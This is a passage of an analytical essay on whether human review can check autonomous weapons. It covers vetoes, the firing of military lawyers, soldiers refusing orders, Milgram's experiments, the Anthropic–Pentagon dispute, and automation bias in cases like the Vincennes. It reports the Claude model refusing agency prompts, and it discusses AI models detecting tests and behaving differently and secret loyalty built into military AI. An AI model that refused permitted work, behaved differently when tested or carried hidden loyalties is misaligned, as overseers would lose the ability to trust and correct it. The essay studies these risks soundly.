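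A veto removes part of this problem, because its holder doesn't have to persuade anybody. An analyst who knows that displaced families are camping in the valley can stop the drone alone. But sometimes no single person has enough information to object. One officer may know that the target profile also fits a type of farm lorry, and another may know that farmers have begun to cross the valley at night. Each fact seems harmless by itself, so neither officer uses the veto, and they discover the danger only if they talk.

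Reviewers also need to combine what each of them knows. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues ran an experiment with four conditions and 12 groups of four students in each. Dissent helped groups distinguish more perspectives, while pausing to recap the discussion step by step helped groups integrate them. After recording their separate judgements, reviewers could go through the combined facts in this way before anyone signs.

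Esser reports a 1993 experiment in which groups that needed unanimity made poorer decisions than groups that decided by majority. However, a chain of vetoes requires unanimity only for an attack, so if people disagree, the drone stays on the ground.

### Likeness, rank and dismissal

People who will disagree are hard to find in armed forces. Most senior officers joined young, went through the same schools and won promotion from boards of officers with similar careers. A major who often blocks a commander's attacks may depend on that commander for a good performance report. Over twenty years, this could remove many habitual objectors without anyone intending it. The effect is probably weaker among lawyers, intelligence analysts, reservists and civilians, who have other professions to return to.

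People also keep quiet in front of those who outrank them. The leaders in the experiments on directive leadership had no real power over their groups, and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that authority can be persuasive even without control over anyone's career. In a headquarters, the leader also has control over careers. American courts-martial reduce the problem by using secret written ballots, which the most junior member counts. Reviewers of an attack could similarly submit their judgements before the commander gives an opinion.

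LeMay's remark to Kennedy shows that not every officer is timid, but LeMay was dissenting in favour of bombing. A service that selects people for boldness may get officers who argue freely with their superiors and still rarely refuse an attack.

Finally, a leader can replace the people who object. On February 21, 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. The Navy's top lawyer had already left, and the admiral doing the job stayed in place, according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025), although some reports counted three dismissals. Outside the Beltway's *Hegseth Fires Service JAGs* points out that the announcement asked for nominations for all three posts and gave no reason.

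Hegseth gave his reasons over the next few days. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice" and do not try to be "roadblocks to anything", and he intended to open up the search for replacements. KTVZ reports that he called the two generals potential "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". Firstpost's *US Defence Secretary fires top military lawyers, says not ‘well-suited’ for duty* (2025) reports that he also said they were not "well-suited" to the job.

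Rosa Brooks, a law professor at Georgetown University, wrote that leaders get rid of lawyers in this way when they plan to break the law. Hegseth called her comments "hyperbole", according to Overt Defense's *Hegseth* (2025). Other critics accepted that civilians should control the armed forces but thought he had misunderstood the lawyers' job. Just Security's *How the Pentagon Personnel Firings Threaten Our Apolitical Military* notes that Congress has barred any officer or Pentagon employee from interfering with these lawyers' independent advice. Senator Hirono (2025) made a similar point about independence in a letter to Hegseth. Former military lawyers formed a working group, now with more than 30 members, to warn that the Pentagon was dismantling its legal safeguards, according to ABA Journal's *Used, Abused, Sidelined*.

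Hegseth has a reasonable point if he meant needless obstruction, since a lawyer who blocks lawful attacks can get soldiers killed. But he did not publicly identify any bad advice from either dismissed general, and anyone with a veto sometimes has to block an attack. The dismissals don't show that any lawyer has since approved an unlawful attack, but they give every military lawyer the same reason to hesitate before objecting. That is a kind of shared failure, because one decision at the top can make hundreds of reviewers more compliant at once, even if they have different information.

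Relying too much on lawyers would have been a mistake even before the dismissals. Maurer (2025) argues in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* that institutional obstacles prevent lawyers in tactical units from serving as a safeguard against misuse of the military.

### Protecting people who disagree

One remedy is to give reviewers a separate reporting line, so that the commander who wants the attack does not decide their pay, postings or promotion. For example, an analyst who checks targets could report to a national intelligence agency. The Pentagon did the opposite when it placed its chief AI officer under an official who approves autonomous weapons.

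Governments can also place legal advisers outside the command. In Israel, the military's chief lawyer takes professional guidance from the civilian attorney general instead of the chief of staff. Outside advisers can refuse a general more easily, but they may know less about the operation and depend even more on the planners' version of the facts. They would need the right to see the video and question the analysts themselves.

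A separate reporting line protects reviewers from people in the other line, but not from anyone who oversees both. Berger and Plummer headed their own legal branches, but both answered to Hegseth. To check a defence secretary or a president, a reviewer needs a position that neither can take away.

When several countries fight as a coalition, for example, each usually sends a "red card" holder to the joint headquarters, an officer who can withdraw that country's forces from a strike. These officers answer to their own governments, which may have stricter rules of engagement than the country leading the coalition or be bound by treaties it has not signed. An American general can't dismiss a British red card holder. With autonomous weapons, each country could keep the launch codes for its own drones, so that the coalition could not use them without consent from that country's officer.

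A red card stops one country from taking part in an attack but doesn't necessarily stop the attack. The coalition's leader can give the target to another country's forces, or avoid asking a country that might object. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, the United States planned missions for some of its aircraft, including stealth bombers, separately from the common NATO list.

Red cards also offer little protection against false information that allies share. In September 2016, American, Australian, British and Danish aircraft took part in an attack near Deir ez-Zor that hit Syrian government soldiers, whom the coalition had mistaken for Islamic State fighters. Each country could have held back its own aircraft, but all four relied on the same mistaken identification.

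## Whether people refuse unlawful orders, and what is lost when machines replace them

A red card holder can refuse an allied general because that general has no power over the holder's career. Most people involved in an attack lack this protection, yet premise 3 requires them to be willing to refuse. Soldiers have sometimes declined to fire on crowds, and a few of those refusals helped bring down governments. But the same armies have killed hundreds at other times, and individual refusals have often failed because someone else took over.

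### Why rulers need soldiers

A ruler who wants to massacre protesters can't do it alone. The philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals but still had to win over his own guards. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of resistance on the same idea, that governments depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can all stop cooperating. The possibility of refusal can protect people even if nobody refuses, because a ruler who doubts the troops may never give the order, though this effect leaves little trace in the historical record.

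Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies the argument to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that the need for people to carry out orders limits how repressive autocrats can be, and that AI would remove this limit. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. That March, he warned that a single leader could in theory control 10 million drones, according to Business Today (2026).

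Amodei worries about democracies as well as dictatorships, since leaders who need so few people could get around the safeguards that keep armies from turning on their own citizens. But he doesn't want a ban, because he thinks democracies may need autonomous weapons to defend themselves. He suggests more direct oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

Suppose each person a ruler orders to join a massacre has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. Somebody will almost certainly refuse if the massacre takes 1,000 soldiers, but if it takes ten drone operators, there is a 90% chance that nobody will. One refusal wouldn't stop the killing, but the soldier who refused would be a witness and perhaps an example to others. The ruler could also choose ten operators for their loyalty much more easily than 1,000 soldiers.

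A drone army would still need mechanics, programmers and factory workers, who could also stop cooperating. However, a mechanic who resigns after seeing an attack on the news is too late to prevent those deaths.

### Crowds that soldiers would not fire on

Kenneth Roth, who led Human Rights Watch for almost three decades, has used Egypt in 2011 as an example of what would be lost if autonomous weapons replaced soldiers. Mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on January 25, and police violence made the protesters more determined, according to Human Rights Watch. The army then announced that it would not use force against them, as *Hell No, We Won't Fire* (Walker, 2011) reported at the time. Armed robots under Mubarak's control would have had no sympathy for the crowd. Mubarak resigned on February 11.

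It is less certain that the soldiers disobeyed an order. The journalist Robert Fisk, quoted in Crooks and Liars (2011), wrote that Mubarak ordered tanks to crush the protest on January 30, and that tank commanders tore off their headsets and phoned relatives in the military, who told them to disobey. But Field Marshal Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, who headed the armed forces, later said that nobody had asked them to fire on the people. The generals also had their own reason to let Mubarak go, since he seemed to be preparing his son, a banker with no military career, to succeed him.

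Their restraint did not last. In January 2012, Roth told reporters in Cairo that military rule had begun well by protecting demonstrators but had taken "a very disturbing turn", according to The World (2017). In July 2013 the army overthrew Mubarak's elected successor, Mohamed Morsi. Five days later, soldiers and police killed at least 50 people protesting against the coup, according to Human Rights First. On August 14, Egyptian forces killed at least 817 people at a sit-in in Cairo's Rabaa al-Adawiya Square, as Democracy Now! reports. The crowds of 2011 had included all sorts of Egyptians, but most people at Rabaa supported Morsi and the Muslim Brotherhood, whom officials and much of the press portrayed as terrorists.

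Something similar happened in Moscow in August 1991, when senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building behind a large crowd. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's counter-terrorist unit, looked at the crowd and decided against storming the building, while several generals stalled or changed sides. The coup collapsed within three days. Many of these officers told their stories after Yeltsin had won, when they had reason to exaggerate their resistance. In October 1993, when Yeltsin was in conflict with parliament, tanks shelled the same building on his orders. The defence minister, Pavel Grachev, had asked for the order in writing. This time parliament's armed supporters had attacked a television centre, so the soldiers had a better reason to obey.

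The opening of the Berlin Wall is a weaker example of refusal than it first seems, because the officer who opened the Bornholmer Strasse checkpoint acted without permission but had not been ordered to shoot. On November 9, 1989, an East German official mistakenly announced that citizens could cross the border immediately, and thousands gathered at the checkpoint. Lieutenant Colonel Harald Jäger repeatedly phoned his superiors, got no useful instructions, and finally opened the barrier.

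In the previous 28 years, at least 140 people had died at the Wall, many of them shot by guards. The guards patrolled in pairs, and their commanders kept changing the pairs so that no two men would trust each other enough to escape together. Each guard was there partly to make sure the other obeyed, so the arrangement only superficially resembled the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

In all three countries, soldiers or guards held back when facing people who looked like their own families and neighbours. An operator who watches foreigners through an infrared camera has much less reason to identify with them. Uprisings are therefore good evidence that autonomous weapons would remove a check on domestic repression, but they give little reason to expect that operators would refuse an unlawful strike abroad.

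Refusals can still matter a great deal. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. This figure almost certainly compares odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, if 30% of campaigns without defections succeeded, 46 times the odds would mean that about 95% of campaigns with defections did.

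This relationship probably exists partly because soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing. The figure also measures only whether campaigns eventually win, and a movement can suffer several massacres before it wins over the army.

### Refusals that stopped nothing

In May 1989 China's leaders ordered troops into Beijing to end the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. Major General Xu Qinxian, the commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his soldiers there on a spoken order. His superiors replaced him, and a court-martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. The 38th went in without him, and its troops were among those who fired on the crowds on the night of June 3. Estimates of the dead range from hundreds to thousands. The leadership had brought in units from several parts of the country, so it didn't depend on any one commander.

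On March 16, 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Some members of the company refused to shoot, but most of those who refused did not try to stop the others. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot from another unit, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to open fire on the Americans if they attacked. He got about a dozen people out, and his angry reports helped persuade commanders to halt the operation. Unlike the soldiers, Thompson had seen the bodies from the air and did not answer to the officers on the ground.

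Supporters of a chain of vetoes can reasonably argue that these cases show why refusal needs legal force. Xu and the soldiers who refused at My Lai had power only over their own part in the killing. If each had held a veto over the whole attack, one refusal would have been enough to stop it. But a veto would have helped in Beijing only if the leadership had been unable to dismiss Xu and give his veto to someone more obedient.

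### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, tested obedience in 1961 and 1962. A volunteer played a teacher who had to give a learner an electric shock for each wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but he protested, demanded to be let out and eventually fell silent. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. Milgram varied the situation and counted how many people continued to 450 volts.

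| Situation | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Experimenter gave orders by telephone | About one in five |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 0 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| A fellow teacher pressed the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

When two fellow teachers, both actors, quit at 150 and 210 volts, most volunteers soon stopped too. This suggests that people refuse more readily after seeing someone else do it. If the first refusal automatically cancels an attack, this effect hardly matters. But if a commander can replace the person who refuses, as happened in Beijing, stopping the attack may depend on the replacement knowing about the first refusal and refusing too.

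Reviewers should be able to see each other's refusals once they have all recorded their separate judgements. A new reviewer brought in after a refusal should also receive the earlier reviewer's reasons.

The last row of the table gives stronger reason to doubt that a chain of vetoes would work. When volunteers only read out the questions and another person gave the shocks, 7.5% broke off before the end, compared with 35% of those who pressed the switch themselves. People who prepare attacks divide the work in much the same way. The analyst who confirms a location and the lawyer who comments on a file do not launch the drone themselves.

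Suppose these rates applied to an unlawful attack that any one person could stop. One person doing the whole job would let it through 65% of the time. Three people each doing a small part would let it through 0.925^3, or 79%, of the time, if they decided independently. It would take six people doing small parts to stop the attack more often than one person doing the whole job. Real officers won't behave at exactly these rates, but the calculation shows that adding people can make an unlawful order easier to carry out if each person feels less responsible as a result. To counter this, each reviewer could sign a statement that the attack will go ahead on their authority.

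Distance may also affect whether people obey. More of Milgram's volunteers obeyed when they couldn't see the learner, and fewer obeyed when the experimenter wasn't in the room. Both factors may make refusal harder for drone operators, who are often far from the people they might kill and whose commanders can watch the same video and talk to them continuously.

Critics have found serious problems with Milgram's experiments. The psychologist Gina Perry searched his archive and found that the experimenter often went well beyond his script to keep people going. Many volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake, and a 2020 analysis by Perry and colleagues found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that volunteers continued because they identified with the scientific project, since direct orders such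 as "you have no other choice" worked badly. Milgram also deceived people and distressed many of them, so nobody could repeat the full study today under normal ethical rules.

Jerry Burger's partial replication in 2009 stopped at 150 volts, because most of Milgram's volunteers who went past that point continued to the end. In Burger's study, 70% of participants were ready to continue. When participants first saw one other person refuse, 63% were, a difference too small to be statistically significant. A single dissenter may achieve much less than Milgram's two. Most of Milgram's variations also tested only 40 people each, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap between 10% and 92.5% is too large to be chance, but it comes from a laboratory where nobody risked a court-martial by refusing.

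### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If a handful of operators can control thousands of weapons, few people are left to refuse unlawful orders, but the people who build the weapons might refuse to work on them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let its contract lapse, but other companies continued the work.

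A larger dispute began in late 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its AI model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

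Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that current AI models are too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons can't be trusted to show the judgement that professional troops show every day. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence. He also said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research on reliability.

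Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an attack, even if the supplier meant the call as a concession.

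The Pentagon also had an argument from democracy. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides may have disagreed less about current weapons than about who should set the limits on future ones.

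On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk and banned military contractors from doing business with it. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

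Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She found no evidence that Anthropic could change or shut down Claude on military systems, or even see how the Pentagon used it. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

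On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law does not require the supplier to have hostile intentions. The Pentagon had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the judges found it reasonable to fear deaths if the model refused during an operation. They concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills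 Kramer worries about where the ruling could lead, and asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse thought a rehearing was likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts. In September it was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

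Requiring a supplier's approval is a weak check on military AI. Anthropic's limits existed only in contracts, and a company that can't see how customers use its model can't object to an individual attack. It could refuse to support a whole class of weapons, but the Pentagon could buy from someone else. June's presidential memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling military AI without the government's approval.

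Yet some others in the industry supported or imitated the refusal. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In July OpenAI published principles that bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" under its Pentagon contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If every leading supplier insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace them. That would also give a few companies real power over national defence, which is what Hegseth objects to. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to gain power. Congress could impose the same limit by law, with far more legitimacy.

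### Machines that decline orders

Designers could also build weapons that refuse unlawful orders. Simple versions already exist, such as drones whose software keeps them out of forbidden areas. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a more ambitious version, an "ethical governor" that would check each attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues more generally that designers should make AI agents refuse to break certain laws, even when users order them to.

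The main attraction of software that refuses unlawful orders is that it could restore some of the restraint a ruler escapes by replacing soldiers. A drone has no career to protect and no comrades to avenge. If the software works, a ruler can't get around a refusal by giving the order to another drone, as China's leaders did by replacing Xu as commander. Engineers can also test the software against thousands of unlawful orders before anyone uses it in war, which nobody can do with a colonel. Such tests are imperfect, because advanced AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

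But whoever controls a drone's software can decide which orders it refuses. A government planning a massacre could delete the rule against unlawful attacks or train a new model without it. It could also keep the rule and give the drone false information. If planners describe the displaced families' camp in the valley as an enemy barracks, a drone that follows the rule perfectly may still attack it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that someone could also secretly build loyalty to one person or group into military AI. The drones would then refuse orders from everyone else, including the lawful government.

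Mistaken refusals could also be disastrous. One nervous soldier who wrongly holds fire is a small problem, but a software error could ground every drone of the same type at once. Enemies would try to cause mistaken refusals, for example by painting hospital symbols on ammunition trucks. The Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse during an operation is therefore reasonable, though the evidence from the California case is mild. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court's ruling still gives suppliers a commercial reason to sell the armed forces models that refuse less.

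Letting machines refuse orders also conflicts with human control. An AI system that overrides its commanders whenever it judges them wrong may be mistaken, and people need to be able to correct it. This objection is strongest against a machine that takes action of its own, such as firing on the soldiers who gave the order, as Thompson told his crew to do. It is weaker against a drone that only stays on the ground and reports the order to someone outside the chain of command, but people can still die if that drone was supposed to protect troops under attack.

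The most promising use of machine refusal is therefore narrow. Drones could be built so that they can't arm inside their own country unless a judge and a military commander both supply codes, and so that engineers can't remove that rule unless both consent. Criminal orders to fire on citizens are rare and seldom urgent, so the rule would prevent few justified attacks except during an invasion. The law would need an exception for invasions. A ruler would try to use that exception, and somebody would have to be willing to say that no invasion was under way.

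## Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

An officer willing to refuse a bad attack must first recognise that it is bad. Premise 4 requires people to have the time and information to judge, but when software has picked the target, much of their information comes from the machine they are checking. Suppose the drone over the wooded valley sends back video of a vehicle under the trees, in a box labelled "launcher, 93%", and the operator has a few minutes to abort. If the vehicle is really a farm lorry and the operator trusts the label, the attack will go ahead and could kill the driver.

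### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It leads to commission errors, where someone acts on a wrong prompt, such as the label on the lorry, and omission errors, where someone misses a problem, such as tents beside a real launcher, because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

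The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier measured both kinds of error in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flying tasks, half of them with a computer aid that alerted them to events requiring a response. The aid missed six of 100 events. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and their gauges were always right. Students with the aid still performed better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses in 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

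A second experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), tested whether adding another person helps. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot shared the monitoring while also solving arithmetic problems. Pairs did no better than individuals. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, or 54%. If two people had checked independently and either could have stopped the response, pairs would have followed only about 29%.

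Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Explaining automation bias and the two errors to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. It did not reduce omissions, perhaps because people who get no prompt, unlike those who get a wrong one, have nothing to remind them to check.

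These were students with nothing at stake, but professional pilots make such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots formally accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Requiring each reviewer to sign for an attack may therefore achieve little if signing becomes routine.

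### Experience with AI, from the public to West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was sometimes wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

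People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. A short introduction to targeting software might therefore make officers trust it more than they should, although the survey compared different people rather than following the same people through a course.

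In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier scenarios, in which the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for civilians. Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether it was a human or an AI made little difference.

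Military training may explain some of this, but the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They scored 77% during practice, against 52% for the civilians, who could have scored 50% by guessing. The difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets may have differed in other ways, such as taking the task more seriously.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to the AI's advice. Only about half the advice was correct, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all trials would mean rejecting nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

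### A replica targeting system and 2,015 Israeli personnel

In the newest study, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross recreated the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military uses. They tested how it influenced strike decisions in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel.

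Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system rather than from human intelligence officers. The difference was largest when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that more detailed information eliminated the difference, and that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The explanations also encouraged participants to evaluate the system's advice more thoughtfully, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

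This study is important evidence against the common assumption that people will approve whatever targeting software proposes. Shereshevsky points out that legal scholars often repeat that assumption without testing it. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

However, people who trust a machine less than a colleague do not necessarily catch more of its mistakes. A sceptical reviewer who rejects one machine proposal in five at random still approves 80% of the bad ones. Explanations could help reviewers recognise and approve good proposals, but a detailed explanation based on a false report could also persuade them to approve an attack they would otherwise have questioned.

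The experiment also could not reproduce the pressure of a long campaign, such as the one in Gaza, where reviewers reportedly spent only seconds on some targets. Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about automation bias. In his example, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 in a day. He is concerned that armies will destroy far more while staying within the law, but having more targets can also lead to more wrongful attacks. Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those. They would approve one wrongful attack every two years if they reviewed 100 proposals a year, and about 91 a year if they reviewed 50 a day.

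### When people give way to the machine

Other recent experiments have found the opposite. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. When a robot giving random advice disagreed with their identifications, they reversed 58.3% of them, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

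In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked people whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the screen (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, 2026). The labels had no significant effect in straightforward scenes where people trusted their own eyes.

These results are compatible if people rely on a machine mainly when they are unsure. In Holbrook's experiment, participants who switched to the robot's answer had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49% on average, compared with 66% for those who kept their own. The operator of the drone in the valley is therefore most likely to accept the label on a cloudy day, when the software may also be least reliable.

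Expertise helps people catch a machine's mistakes, but even experts can miss many of them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks like their normal work. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

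Reliable software can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Armed forces should still want accurate software. If software errs in 2% of cases and reviewers catch half of those errors, errors get through in 1% of cases. With software that errs in 10% of cases, errors get through in 2% even if reviewers catch four-fifths of them. But a government that expects reviewers to catch four-fifths of very accurate software's errors will overestimate how safe the software is.

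### USS Vincennes and the aircraft that was climbing

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's armed forces also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracking, displays and weapons control. The US Navy's investigation compared Aegis's recorded data with what the crew had reported.

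| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | Civilian code | Military code that the crew linked to F-14s |

The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the identification equipment pointed there. A sailor checked a list of airline schedules but missed the flight. At least one person warned the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be an airliner. But the crew knew that F-14s had recently arrived at Bandar Abbas, and after someone reported one, others interpreted new information to fit that report. Investigators attributed much of the error to stress and the unconscious distortion of data.

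Poor display design may have contributed. The large screens showed where the aircraft was but not whether it was climbing, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. Aegis also changed the aircraft's track number during the approach. Some later analysts think that when Rogers asked about the old number, the system had already given it to a different aircraft, which really was descending.

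Aegis had the correct data on the airliner, but the crew had marked the track as an assumed enemy, and the screens did not clearly identify it as civilian. The crew had to work out the right answer from several readings in under four minutes, during a gun battle. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate the case for algorithm aversion when they write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output.

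David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides about 18 miles away, was following the same aircraft. He could see that it was climbing, and his ship detected no fighter radar from it, so he decided that it was not a threat. He later wrote that he was astonished when Vincennes announced that it would fire. His separate view of the aircraft could have exposed the mistake, but he did not challenge the decision, partly because he assumed that the more advanced cruiser had better information.

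### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that requiring a person to approve each attack creates a natural fail-safe, because that person can stop a malfunctioning weapon after one mistake, whereas an autonomous weapon might keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, shows how this fail-safe can break down. In automatic mode, a Patriot fires at anything that meets its criteria unless the crew stops it. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must order each launch.

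On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. Based on the jet's flight path, the Patriot's software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the Patriot's own. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they accepted the classification.

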